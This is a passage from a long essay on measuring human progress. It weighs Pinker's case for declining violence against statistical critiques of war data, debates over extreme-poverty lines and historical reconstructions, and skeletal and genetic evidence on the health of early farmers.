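Hardly anyone wants to be attacked or killed, so a lasting fall in violence would be welfare progress by almost any standard. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argues that violence has fallen over thousands of years and that people may now live in the most peaceful era in history. His evidence comes from forager societies, murder records and lists of wars. These sources differ greatly in quality, and the case for a decline is much stronger for murder than for war.

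### Violence before states

For prehistory, Pinker relies on the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley and the economist Samuel Bowles. Bowles collected 15 archaeological studies, based on signs of killing such as arrowheads lodged in bone, and 8 studies of foragers whom anthropologists had observed. In both sets, fighting between groups caused about 14% of deaths on average. Pinker puts the share for the whole world in the twentieth century at about 3%, even counting genocides and man-made famines.

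Critics object mainly to how Bowles chose his cases. Mogensen (2021) points out in *Is War Declining?* that Bowles seems to have searched for studies that reported violence between groups, so peaceful societies were less likely to be included. The anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg instead took a random sample of mobile foragers from a standard list of cultures. In about half of these societies, they found no killing that involved more than one attacker. Brian Ferguson surveyed the whole archaeological record for Europe and the Near East and found that signs of war were rare in the earliest remains and became common only later.

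Fry also found that Paraguayans had shot all 46 people Bowles counted as "war deaths" among the Aché of Paraguay, and that Venezuelan ranchers had massacred the Hiwi. These two peoples had the highest and third-highest death rates of the eight. When Fry removed them, along with one group that grew crops and another that was partly settled, the average fell to 7%. That is still more than double Pinker's figure for the twentieth century, but it comes from only four small societies.

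Bowles replied that the foragers in Fry and Söderberg's sample lived under states that had already suppressed much of the fighting. The Inupiaq of Alaska, for example, often fought one another before the American government took control. Modern foragers may therefore have been more peaceful than their ancestors in some places, while in others they may have been victims of armed settlers more often. Neither sample is a reliable guide to how people lived 50,000 years ago.

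Small groups also tend to lose a larger share of their members when they fight. A raid that kills 5 people in a band of 50 kills a tenth of the band, while a country of 50 million would have to lose 5 million people to match it. The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt found that the share of people killed falls as population grows, among states, stateless societies and chimpanzees. They conclude that people in small societies were not more violent by nature. Their argument bears on whether people became less aggressive, but much less on whether they became safer, because a forager faced the same risk of a violent death whatever the explanation.

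Pinker says he is comparing people without states to people with them, so his argument doesn't depend on whether the earliest foragers were peaceful. But over the longer history, if Ferguson is right, violence between groups first rose as people settled and formed hierarchies, and fell only much later.

### Murder in Europe

The evidence on murder is better, because European courts and coroners have recorded killings since the Middle Ages. The criminologist Manuel Eisner gathered several hundred estimates from such records and combined them with modern national statistics. His averages for the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries are about 23 homicides per 100,000 people a year in England, 37 in Germany and Switzerland, 47 in the Low Countries and 56 in Italy. By the second half of the twentieth century, the rates in all these places had fallen to between about 1 and 1.5, roughly a 25- to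 50-fold decline.

The medieval figures are rough. Most come from single towns or counties whose populations historians have to guess, and medieval people often died of wounds that a hospital could now treat. But even if modern surgeons could have saved three of every four medieval English victims, the homicide rate would still have been about 6 per 100,000, several times the modern one. Medicine also can't explain the timing of the decline, because England's rate had fallen to about 7 by the sixteenth century and below 2 by the eighteenth, before surgeons knew how to prevent infection.

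The decline was uneven. Italy's homicide rate was still above 40 per 100,000 when England's was about 7, and murder became more common in most Western countries between the 1960s and the early 1990s before falling again. There is no comparable series for most of Asia, Africa or the Americas. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that about 458,000 people died by homicide worldwide in 2021, or 5.8 per 100,000. The rate was much higher in the Americas than in Europe.

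Europeans benefited from this decline, but so did their rulers. A king who suppressed feuds gained taxpayers and soldiers, and kept the right to punish for himself. The figures alone can't show whether violence fell because the culture responded to people's interests or because the state grew stronger.

### Why a few wars dominate the total

Wars vary in size far more than most things people measure. The standard list of wars between states, from the American project Correlates of War, covers 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Half of them killed fewer than about 7,900 soldiers. The Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many.

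Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because extreme values are rare but not nearly as rare as they would be on a bell curve. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed in the 1940s that the sizes of wars roughly follow a power law. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, confirmed this for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. With his estimate of the curve's steepness:

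P(a war kills at least x people) is proportional to x^(−0.53)

Each tenfold increase in size therefore multiplies the probability by 10^(−0.53), or about 0.3. Of 1,000 wars that killed at least 10,000 soldiers, about 300 would kill at least 100,000, about 90 at least a million, and about 26 at least ten million. Clauset calculates that if the heights of Americans followed a power law with today's average, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past these people in a line could see thousands of tiny ones and form far too low an estimate of the average.

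Decades of peace can mislead in the same way. If huge wars start at random, at an average rate of r per year, the chance of having none in t years is:

P(none) = e^(−r·t)

If wars on the scale of the Second World War came once a century on average (r = 0.01), the chance of none in the 81 years since 1945 would be e^(−0.81), or about 44%. If the true rate had fallen to one in 500 years, the chance would be about 85%. Cutting the rate by four-fifths would therefore make the long absence of such a war only about twice as probable. At the old rate, it would take about 300 years for the chance of having no such war to fall below 5%, the level at which researchers usually reject an explanation.

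### Did the risk of war fall after 1945?

The historian John Gaddis called the period since 1945, in which the great powers have avoided fighting one another on the scale of the World Wars, the "Long Peace". Pinker counts it among the main declines in violence. His critics accept that fewer people died in battle after 1945 but doubt that the underlying danger of war changed.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, compiled 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people. Because old death tolls are unreliable, they repeated their analysis with different estimates and with some conflicts left out, and the results barely changed. For the period since 1500, they could not reject the hypothesis that large wars arrive at random at a constant rate. Wars that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart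 on average, so six or seven decades without one is unremarkable. They present their results as contradicting Pinker, though they also say the data are not evidence for or against a change.

The second of these statements is better supported. In his talk *Pinker versus Taleb*, Spagat (2017), an economist who studies war, compares their test to tossing a coin 550 times. Suppose a fair coin lands heads on 250 of the first 500 tosses, then someone bends it and it lands heads on 35 of the last 50. A test of all 550 tosses would miss the change, because 285 heads is well within the normal range for a fair coin, but a test of the last 50 would detect it. A fair coin gives 35 or more heads in 50 tosses only about once in 300 tries. Researchers likewise have to compare the periods before and after 1945 to find out whether war changed.

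Clauset tested whether chance could explain why large wars have been less frequent since 1940. He counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. Such a war began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, but only every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. He then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the starting dates of all 95 wars but drawing their sizes at random from the whole list. In 62% of these histories, some 64-year stretch had no more large wars than 1940 to 2003 did. He estimates that the pattern would have to continue for about another century to be distinguishable from chance. If the risk is constant, there is a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years.

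Clauset claims only that any change cannot have been dramatic. Spagat adds that the same data could not rule out a steady decline. Because the test rejects neither constant danger nor falling danger, it is a poor reason to believe in either.

### Pinker's reply

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an earlier essay by Taleb, Pinker says that he never called a huge war impossible and that his book explains heavy tails at length. He treats the Long Peace as a fact about the past that needs explaining. Most of the book is about other forms of violence, such as slavery, torture and lynching, which do not jump a thousandfold from one decade to the next as war deaths can.

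Pinker doubts that the peace was luck mainly because other things changed at the same time. Rich countries shortened military service, spent less of their income on arms and stopped planning wars against one another, and conquest of territory almost disappeared. Looking at such changes is a sensible response to the shortage of data on wars. Few people think France and Germany are as likely to fight now as in 1910, and they don't base that view on a count of wars. But some of the evidence has weakened since Pinker wrote. Russia has tried to conquer a large part of Ukraine, and several European countries have raised military spending and brought back or expanded conscription.

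Pinker also separates the chance of war from the damage the worst war could do. The chance may have fallen while the potential damage rose because of nuclear weapons. If so, he thinks, there is no good answer to whether the world is safer overall.

Pinker calculated that if great powers had kept fighting each other at their average rate since 1495, the chance of at most one war among them in the 65 years after 1945 would have been about 1 in 1,000. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller calculated a 24% chance of seventy years without a great-power war. Mogensen is puzzled that the two figures differ so much, since both rely mostly on the same historical list. Pinker and Braumoeller probably counted different events. Pinker's figure implies a great-power war about every seven years, while Braumoeller assumed a 2% chance each year, or one war every fifty years, and described these wars as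 "systemic". Great powers may well have stopped fighting their frequent smaller wars, even if it is too early to tell whether they have stopped fighting the enormous ones.

### Wars per pair of states

Braumoeller also asked how readily states start wars when they have the opportunity. The number of countries has grown greatly since 1816, which gives them more chances to fight. Fifty countries form 1,225 possible pairs, and 200 form 19,900. If the number of wars stayed the same, the rate per pair would fall to about a sixteenth. Clauset warns that dividing by all pairs can make war seem to have declined, because most pairs, such as Bolivia and Nepal, were never likely to fight.

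Braumoeller therefore counted only pairs of states that could realistically fight each other. On this measure, states became more likely to start conflicts over most of the past two centuries. Apart from the World Wars, the Cold War was the most conflict-prone period since Napoleon, and the rate fell only when the Cold War ended. For larger conflicts alone, he found no decline even then. *An End to War?*, the Mershon Center's summary of his project, calls the apparent decline of war a statistical anomaly.

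This is strong evidence against the idea that governments have gradually learned to dislike war. It doesn't settle whether people are safer, because Braumoeller measures how often fighting starts and counts a small border war the same as a world war.

### Studies that find a turning point

Other researchers have used methods that estimate when a change occurred. In an analysis for the University of Oslo, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort examined the 51 deadliest of Clauset's 95 wars and found the clearest break in February 1965, as the Vietnam War escalated. Wars after that date were smaller, and a difference that large would arise by chance only 7 times in 1,000. But that figure overstates the evidence, because Hjort had picked the date that made the difference clearest. His general test, which did not assume a break, found no significant result, and a version tuned to detect a break came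 close to significance but did not reach it.

*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) later modelled all 95 wars and found that 1950 was the most likely turning point. Nygård told Apollon, the university's research magazine, that wars since the Korean War had killed a quarter as many people as wars before it. Hjort added that the change might have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War instead.

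Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, made fewer assumptions, estimating the number of changes from the data and not requiring war sizes to follow a particular curve. They found breaks around 1910 and 1950, and others around the 1830s and 1994. These dates suggest an exceptionally violent half-century rather than a long, steady decline. *Pi-Change* (2026) also finds two main breaks, but its method assumes in advance that breaks are likely at the World Wars, so it adds little independent support.

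Which wars are counted may matter as much as the method. The Correlates of War list of wars between states leaves out nineteenth-century wars unless Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore records no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, when European armies were conquering much of both. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel used a newer list of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011 that drops this rule. On this list, about 1.34 wars began each year before 1951. At that rate, about 82 would have begun from 1951 to 2011, but 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few wars would be below 1 in 10,000.

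Spagat and colleagues provide the best evidence that war became less frequent, but their result is weaker for large wars. When they left out wars that killed fewer than about 8,000 soldiers, they could no longer confidently rule out an unchanged rate. They point out that so few larger wars occurred that their test would often miss a real decline of 30%. Their list also stops in 2011 and excludes guerrilla wars with no conventional fighting.

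The newer list also shows that more wars began each year in the nineteenth century, many of them colonial, than in the twentieth. But Gat (2019), in *Is War Declining*, dates the decline of war to 1815, because the three longest periods of peace between great powers have all come since then. In the nineteenth century, the great powers were avoiding war with rivals who could hit back while fighting people who mostly could not, as one would expect if peace served those with the power to demand it.

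### What battle deaths leave out

Nearly all of these studies count only soldiers killed in battle, because historians have no consistent long-run figures for civilians. Battle deaths can be a small fraction of the total. Historians commonly estimate that 20 million people, mostly civilians, died in the Taiping Rebellion in China in the 1850s and 1860s. The Correlates of War dataset records about 111,000 battle deaths for that war, and covers only its later part.

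Better medicine also lowers battle deaths without making armies less violent. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that the number of soldiers wounded for each one killed has risen from fewer than two in 1750 to more than six today. She still finds a fall in casualties after allowing for this. But battle deaths understate how dangerous earlier wars were, because they exclude deaths from disease. Spagat and colleagues note that disease killed more American soldiers than the enemy did in every American war before the Second World War.

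### Counts, rates and the violence of 2025

The most widely used current figures come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records begin in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. These eight included the wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Iran and Israel, and fighting between India and Pakistan.

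UCDP divides organised violence into three categories. The table converts UCDP's 2025 death counts into rates, using a world population of 8.2 billion. The figure for state-based conflict is the total minus the other two categories.

| Category | Deaths in 2025 | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| State-based conflict (a government on at least one side) | about 153,600 | 1.9 |
| One-sided violence (deliberate killing of civilians) | about 76,500 | 0.9 |
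| Non-state conflict (such as fighting between drug cartels) | about 14,500 | 0.2 |
| Total | about 244,600 | 3.0 |

Nearly a third of the victims died in one-sided violence, though some summaries wrongly describe the whole total as battle deaths. One-sided killings increased more than fivefold in a year, mainly because of massacres in and around the Sudanese city of El Fasher. *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026), a report for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), uses UCDP data but gives a slightly higher total of more than 255,000. It also lists the killings in Sudan among the causes of high "battle-related deaths", although UCDP counts one-sided violence separately.

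The number of conflicts is a poor measure of the amount of violence. UCDP counts a conflict once it causes 25 battle deaths in a year, so a border clash counts as much as the war in Ukraine, which killed at least 94,700 people in 2025. Only 13 of that year's 65 conflicts reached 1,000 battle deaths, UCDP's threshold for a war, though that was the most wars since 1992.

Death counts and death rates can also show different trends. If 244,600 people had died in organised violence in 1950, when the world had about 2.5 billion people, the rate would have been nearly 10 per 100,000 rather than 3. The rate is the better measure of an average person's risk, but a worse guide to how warlike governments are, because population growth alone can lower it. Clauset points out that dividing by world population assumes that a war in Yemen should become more violent if Canada's population doubles. The psychologist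 Robert Epstein objected to Pinker on moral grounds, asking why anyone should be content with a relative decline if just as many people die.

Wars can rank very differently by total deaths than by deaths as a share of world population. By total battle deaths, the Second World War was the deadliest war in history. Pinker, who divides by world population, ranks it ninth, well behind the An Lushan Rebellion in eighth-century China. He puts the toll of that rebellion at 36 million, a figure that comes from comparing censuses taken before and after it. But the rebellion also crippled the government that took the censuses, so many of the missing people may have gone uncounted. Cirillo and Taleb use 13 million and think the true number could be ten times lower. Pinker concedes, as *Organized violence as a never-ending story?* notes, that "we will never really know which was the worst century".

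Neither one bad year nor a few good decades can settle whether violence has declined, but the growing number of conflicts between states is a worse sign than the total number of conflicts. Using yearly battle deaths since 1946, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, found that deaths in a continuing war are about as likely to rise tenfold from one year to the next as to fall tenfold. Civil wars tend to calm down once they become very large, but wars between states keep the same risk of growing. Since 1946 there have been five times as many civil wars as wars between states, but the average war between states has killed more than four times as many people in battle as the average civil war. The eight conflicts between states in 2025 were about an eighth of the total, but they are the most likely to grow into a war large enough to end the Long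 Peace.

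## Does the choice of indicators produce the trend?

Lifespans, incomes, legal rights and murder rates are a small sample of what one could measure about the past. If people pick measures because they know those measures improved, their charts will show progress even if good and bad changes balanced out.

### Butterfield's complaint

In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield accused other historians of studying the past with constant reference to the present. The Whigs were the British party most associated with Parliament and religious toleration. Historians in their tradition sorted earlier people into those who had helped bring about modern liberty and those who had hindered it. They left out much of what didn't fit, and this selection made their story lead to the present.

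Butterfield's main example is religious liberty, which these historians traced back to Martin Luther. He answers that Luther backed away from freedom once he saw some of its consequences, and that sixteenth-century Protestants and Catholics each wanted one true religion to govern church and society. Toleration developed because two such religions had to share a country. Historians also credited Calvinists with advancing liberty, but where Calvinists had no rivals, in Geneva and New England, they were often illiberal. Butterfield thinks the Puritans helped liberty in England because they spent so long as a minority opposed to the government.

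Butterfield's charge concerns method, and he doesn't deny that things improved. He accepts that historians may believe in progress if they remember that it is an assumption, and he thinks detailed research shows "how crooked and perverse the ways of progress are". The conservative writer Paul Gottfried even finds Butterfield somewhat whiggish for describing constitutional government and religious liberty as a joint achievement of Whigs and Tories.

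### Four ways to select a trend

Writers can select statistics in similar ways, most simply by choosing measures that rose. If 20 indicators each had an even chance of rising or falling, about 10 would rise, and a book that charted only those 10 would show only progress. The Consilience Project, which publishes essays on technology and society, objects that the usual measures leave out side effects. Leaded petrol, for example, made engines run better from the 1920s but released a nerve poison into the air. This objection is weaker against broad measures such as life expectancy, which rose even though it reflects deaths from lead and asbestos. But life expectancy doesn't measure the damage lead did to children's intelligence.

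A chart can also start at a low point. The best-known chart of world poverty begins in 1820. Sullivan and Hickel's *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (2023) points out that, by the Maddison Project's estimates, income per person fell by 43% in China and 32% in Mexico between 1700 and 1820. Part of the later rise in those countries was therefore a recovery, like the rise in English life expectancy after 1750.

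Lists of moral gains have a different bias, because they usually record the end of harms that people have already condemned, such as slavery and judicial torture. A harm that most people still accept won't be on the list, however fast it is growing. For decades hardly anyone counted the spread of leaded petrol as a decline, but when governments banned it, people counted the bans as progress. The list therefore shows a gain when a society creates a harm and then abolishes it, even though the society has only returned to where it started.

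Later generations can also disown reforms that turned out badly. Many self-described progressives once supported eugenics and Prohibition, though histories of progress now seldom include them as progressive reforms. If a movement wins ten reforms and four do harm, its record is six out of ten, but it looks like six out of six once later generations disown the harmful ones.

Uncounted harms and reforms that people later disowned mainly distort claims about moral progress. Child mortality is less open to this problem because whether a child survived doesn't depend on later judgment. Poverty is harder to classify, because someone has to decide who counts as poor.

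### Where to draw the poverty line

In January 2019 Bill Gates shared a chart by Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, showing extreme poverty falling from 94% of the world's people in 1820 to 10% today. The anthropologist Jason Hickel attacked the chart in the *Guardian*. Pinker defended it in an email, which Why Evolution Is True published in *Is the world really getting poorer* (2019), and Hickel replied with *A letter to Steven Pinker (and Bill Gates, for that matter)*.

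The chart counted people as extremely poor if they lived on less per day than $1.90 would have bought in the United States in 2011. The World Bank derived its original line, a dollar a day in 1985 prices, from the national poverty lines of low-income countries. It now uses $3 in 2021 prices. By that standard, according to *Has Extreme Poverty Really Plunged Since the 1980s* (2025), extreme poverty fell from 47% in 1981 to around 10%.

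Hickel considers the $1.90 poverty line far too low. He notes that 700 million people fell below it when the United Nations counted 815 million who lacked even minimal calories. He prefers $7.40, one researcher's estimate of what people need for a normal lifespan. The share of people below $7.40 fell only from 71% in 1981 to 58% in 2013, while their number rose from 3.2 billion to 4.2 billion.

Pinker argues that the choice of poverty line is irrelevant because the whole distribution of incomes has moved up. He is right that the share of the world's people in poverty has fallen whichever line is used, but the size of the fall depends on the line. The share also did not fall everywhere. Hickel reports that outside China, the share of people living below $7.40 a day rose from 62% to 68% between 1980 and 2000.

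Noahpinion's *Against Hickelism* objects that a high poverty line can also hide gains. A family that goes from $1.50 to $6 a day per person may eat properly for the first time, but it still counts as poor under Hickel's $7.40 line. Population growth raised the number of people below that line, but Hickel's own figures imply that the number above it rose faster, from about 1.3 billion to 3 billion.

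### Reconstructing poverty before surveys

The chart's figures after 1981 come from household surveys, while earlier ones were reconstructed from income per person and estimates of inequality (Our World in Data, *Share of population living in extreme poverty*, 2023).

The economic historian Michail Moatsos uses a standard way of making such reconstructions in *Global extreme poverty* (2021). Where he has no survey, he assumes that incomes follow a log-normal curve, on which most people earn less than the average and a few earn far more. The share of people below a poverty line is then:

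share poor = Φ( ln(line ÷ average income) ÷ s + s ÷ 2 )

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, and s increases with inequality. The usual measure of inequality, the Gini index, is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. The table uses invented incomes and a poverty line of $1.90.

| Assumption | Average income per day | Gini | Share poor |
|---|---|---|---|
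| Recorded income only | $2.50 | 0.5 | 58% |
| Add 50 cents of unrecorded food and fuel | $3.00 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Also assume a more equal society | $3.00 | 0.4 | 40% |

Two modest changes reduce the estimate by almost a third, and historians of 1820 often lack the evidence to choose between them. Hickel thinks the errors are also biased. If a colonial government turned village farms into cotton plantations, recorded income could rise while the villagers lost their food. Sullivan and Hickel note that Indian income per person grew by 27% between 1870 and 1921, while famines killed tens of millions and life expectancy fell by a fifth.

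Defenders of the long series reply that we need it despite its faults. *The Fight against Global Poverty* argues that 30 or even 50 years of data are too few to see where the world started. In *Global poverty over the long-term* (2019), the economist Branko Milanovic praises Roser's work but considers several of the criticisms legitimate. In a summary reproduced in Phenomenal World's *Gap Progression*, he calls it "basically true" that the old income figures omit goods people didn't buy with cash. He also agrees that the nineteenth-century inequality estimates are guesses, but describes the claim that the $1.90 poverty line is too low as disputed.

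### Counting the cost of basic needs

The economic historian Robert Allen proposed replacing the single line with the local cost of staying alive. He calculates the cheapest combination of foods that supplies a basic diet, including 2,100 calories, 50 grams of protein and 34 grams of fat a day. He then adds the cost of minimal housing, clothing and fuel. Anyone who can't afford the total counts as extremely poor.

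Moatsos applied a version of this method to nearly the whole world, and Our World in Data publishes his results beside the $1.90 series. He estimates that the share of people in extreme poverty fell from 76% in 1820 to 10% in 2018. The number of extremely poor people rose from about 760 million in 1820 to 2 billion in 1995, then fell back to about 760 million by 2018. Between 1820 and 2018, the number of people who were not extremely poor grew from about 240 million to nearly 7 billion.

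His early figures still depend on reconstructed incomes, and he rates the data for every region in 1820 and 1870 as low quality. He puts extreme poverty at 80% in Britain and 65% in India in 1820. Allen used old tables of social classes and surveys by the East India Company, and found that extreme poverty was below 10% in England by 1688 and 23% in the Indian region of Bihar around 1810. With estimates this far apart, nobody knows how many people were extremely poor in 1820.

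China creates a similar problem for recent decades. At official prices, almost everyone in China could afford the basic diet in 1990, but 68% could not in 1995, after the state had dismantled much of its system for providing cheap food. Moatsos doubts the 1990 figure because shops may have had little to sell at official prices, so he averages it with a much higher estimate of poverty. *New research on global poverty* (Hickel, Moatsos and Sullivan, 2024) uses the official prices, which makes the world's progress look far smaller.

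| Measure | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank, $3 a day | 47% in 1981 | about 10% today |
| Hickel's preferred line, $7.40 a day | 71% in 1981 | 58% in 2013 |
| Basic needs, averaged Chinese estimates (Moatsos) | 40% in 1977 | 10% in 2018 |
| Basic needs, official Chinese prices (Hickel and colleagues) | just under 23% in 1980 | about 17% in 2011 |

### Did early capitalism make people poorer?

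Sullivan and Hickel go further, arguing that the rise of capitalism, which they date to about 1450–1640, made most people's lives worse. They compare labourers' wages with the price of a subsistence basket and add evidence on heights and deaths. In their account, wages fell below subsistence in each region as capitalism reached it, and recovered only when unions, socialist parties and anti-colonial movements grew strong. The recovery began in the 1880s in north-western Europe and around the middle of the twentieth century elsewhere.

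Their count of famine years in western Europe shows how much the starting date matters.

| 1300s | 1400s | 1500s | 1600s | 1700s | 1800s | 1900s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 16 | 46 | 61 | 48 | 26 | 6 |

Famine became much more common as capitalism spread if we measure from the 1400s, but it almost disappeared if we measure from the 1600s. The 1400s were unusually good for survivors because the Black Death had killed so many people that labour was scarce and wages were high. Sullivan and Hickel rightly object to a chart that begins at a low point, but their own European comparison begins near a high point.

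A reply, *Re-examining extreme poverty before and after the transition to capitalism, 1300s–1900s* (2024), agrees that the share of people in extreme poverty probably never reached 90%, but rejects the claim that capitalism made things worse. It dates capitalism from the start of sustained growth in income per person. By that definition, only England and perhaps the Netherlands were capitalist before 1800, and wages there held up better than in the rest of Europe. The reply also adds Japan, which Sullivan and Hickel left out although its wages were in a dataset they used. Japanese labourers earned less than subsistence from 1741 to 1865, mostly before Western powers forced the country open, and their wages rose once it industrialised.

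Japan is good evidence that deep poverty did not require capitalism or colonial rule. But the new definition makes part of the result automatic, because if a country counts as capitalist only once its income keeps growing, capitalist countries will nearly always look better off than others. The reply also accepts that Indian labourers lived better before colonial rule than after it, and disputes only whether capitalism was to blame.

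### What survives every measure

Optimists can fairly say that their critics also choose their data selectively. Hickel leaves China out of his figures for 1980 to 2000, when it had about a fifth of the world's people and one of its fastest-growing economies. He does so because he wants to show that free-market policies did not reduce poverty, and China followed other policies. But someone asking whether human lives improved has no reason to exclude China.

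Some conclusions hold whichever side's indicators one uses. The share of the world's people in poverty has fallen since about 1980 on every measure in the table, though by very different amounts. Hickel calls the gains in life expectancy, child survival and education "fantastic news", and wrote in a later reply on Resilience that he had never claimed poor people were getting poorer. Both sides' evidence also shows workers in north-western Europe doing better from the 1880s at the latest. A steady worldwide fall in poverty since 1820 is not one of these shared conclusions, because misery may have grown in India and some other colonies during the nineteenth century.

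### Asking what people in the past wanted

One remedy is to choose indicators before looking at the results, using what people in the past said they wanted. The English Litany, a prayer congregations recited regularly from the sixteenth century, is a convenient list. It asks God for protection from plague, famine, battle and murder, and for the safety of young children and women in labour. It also asks for deliverance from sedition, heresy and fornication.

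Child survival passes this test most clearly. About half of all children died in premodern times, according to Our World in Data's *Extreme poverty in brief*. Fewer than 1 in 20 now die before the age of five. Access to food passes over the long run, though the share of people worldwide without reliable access rose from 23% to 30% between 2014 and 2020. Safety from murder passes in Europe, but whether safety from war passes is disputed.

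Secularism and sexual freedom fail the test of whether people in the past would have seen them as progress. Butterfield thought that sixteenth-century Protestants and Catholics would both deplore the modern world if they could see it, and that Luther would admit he had done wrong if he had helped to cause it. Small families might fail too, since a seventeenth-century mother could envy a couple in Seoul their child's chance of reaching adulthood and still pity them for having only one.

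The test has its own selection problem, because people in the past disagreed. Slaves wanted freedom and their owners wanted to keep them, so whether abolition passes depends on whose wishes are counted. Protestants facing execution in Catholic countries wanted toleration, and so did Catholics in Protestant England. Some people also objected to modern freedoms because of factual beliefs, such as the belief that God would punish a town for harbouring heretics. Without that belief, they might have changed their minds about toleration. But a modern judge who decides which of their beliefs to correct can bring modern values back into the test.

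The test helps the case for tracking on wants that nearly everyone shared. If values drift at random, people in any age can still approve of their own time, but random drift can't explain why people got what their great-grandparents had wanted. Power might still explain this, since kings had their own reasons to suppress murder. A change in what people wanted also can't explain why child deaths fell late, since parents had always wanted their children to live.

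When people's wants have changed, their present satisfaction is weaker evidence, because their culture helped shape those wants. Stronger evidence comes from people who sought a freedom before their culture approved of it. Roughly 200,000 Protestants left France after Louis XIV outlawed their religion in 1685, even though emigrating was a crime. They clearly wanted freedom of worship for themselves, though they might not have granted it to Catholics.

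## Did farming and early states spread while making lives worse?

People in several parts of the world independently began farming, starting about 12,000 years ago, and by 5,000 years ago farming had replaced foraging as the main way humans fed themselves. But many archaeologists think the first farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them, and worked harder. If they are right, the largest cultural change before industrialisation is a counterexample to the claim that cultural evolution favours what serves people.

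### Shorter farmers

The modern case against early farming began with *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), a volume edited by the anthropologists Mark Nathan Cohen and George Armelagos. Its contributors studied skeletons from 21 societies that took up farming and found that health declined in 19 of them, by the usual count. They looked at adult height and the marks that childhood illness or hunger can leave, such as pitted skulls and grooves in tooth enamel. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that later research largely confirmed the fall in height, with some exceptions, and attributes the fall to narrower diets, famine and the infections of settled life.

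But height is also largely inherited, and much of Europe's farming arrived with migrants from the south-east, so skeletons from before and after the change often belong to different populations. According to *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia*, European foragers had genes for tallness, and genetically predicted height dropped sharply when farming arrived.

Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the effects of genes and living conditions on height. For 167 ancient Europeans, they compared the height predicted from DNA with the height estimated from limb bones. Relative to earlier foragers, people of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were 3.8 centimetres shorter than their genes predicted. When the researchers also adjusted for ancestry, the gap shrank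 to 2.8 centimetres and was no longer statistically significant. The adjustment may have removed some of the real effect, because farming and new ancestry arrived together. The data are also limited. In the study's 2021 preprint, only 24 of 160 skeletons were older than farming, and the genetic prediction explained just 4% of the variation in height.

*Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) covers far more people, with 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites between Europe and China, but has no DNA data. In some regions, people had started getting shorter before farming began. Height and weight stayed roughly stable in the Levant and China, where people domesticated local plants over thousands of years while still hunting and gathering. In central and northern Europe, people became taller and heavier at about the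 time a gene for digesting milk in adulthood was spreading.

*Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature of prehistoric Europeans* (Cox, Mathieson and colleagues, 2025), the largest study to combine bones with DNA, found the smallest loss of height. It used the thigh bones of 568 people and found that Neolithic farmers were only modestly shorter than the foragers before them, at least partly for genetic reasons. In *Human evolution*, a commentary on the findings, Rubio Araúna (2025) attributes the drop mainly to ancestry. In Europe, farming itself probably made people at most a few centimetres shorter, and in some other places it may not have reduced height at all. This is much weaker evidence of harm than the figure of 19 societies out of 21.

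### The osteological paradox

Scars on bones are harder to interpret than height. In 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues argued that a healthier population can leave sicker-looking skeletons, which they called the osteological paradox. A scar takes time to form, so it shows that the person survived an illness for a while. People who died quickly have unscarred bones, and so do people who never fell ill.

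Suppose a disease infects 100 children in each of two villages. In the first village, 80 die before the disease can mark their bones, and 20 recover with scarred bones. In the second, where children eat better, 20 die before their bones are marked and 80 recover with scarred bones. An archaeologist who later dug them all up would find scars on 20% of the first village's skeletons and 80% of the second's, and might well conclude that the second village was less healthy.

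Cemetery evidence is misleading in another way, as McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Optimism to Opportunity*. The ten-year-olds in a cemetery are the ones who died at ten, so they were probably frailer than the ten-year-olds who lived. Average height can be misleading for a related reason. If farming kept alive some weak children who would have died as foragers, and they grew into short adults, average height would fall because children's chances of survival had improved.

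Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by checking whether people with scars died younger. In North America, Ancestral Puebloans with grooved enamel did. In medieval London, people whose bone lesions were still active when they died had shorter lives than their peers, while people with healed lesions had longer ones. A count that combines healed and active lesions could therefore indicate either better or worse health. McFadden and colleagues also complain that researchers tend to bring up the paradox when a result surprises them and forget it when the result fits their expectations. Using it only to defend early farming would be the same mistake. The paradox makes the old evidence of decline less certain, but it isn't evidence that farmers were healthier.

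### Foragers who settle down

Studies of living people avoid this problem because researchers can examine the healthy as well as the sick. The Agta of the northern Philippines are especially useful to study because they live in different ways. Some live in camps that move often, mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering, while others live in camps with permanent houses and do more farm work. Comparing these camps avoids many of the other differences that would complicate a comparison between, for example, African foragers and Asian rice farmers.

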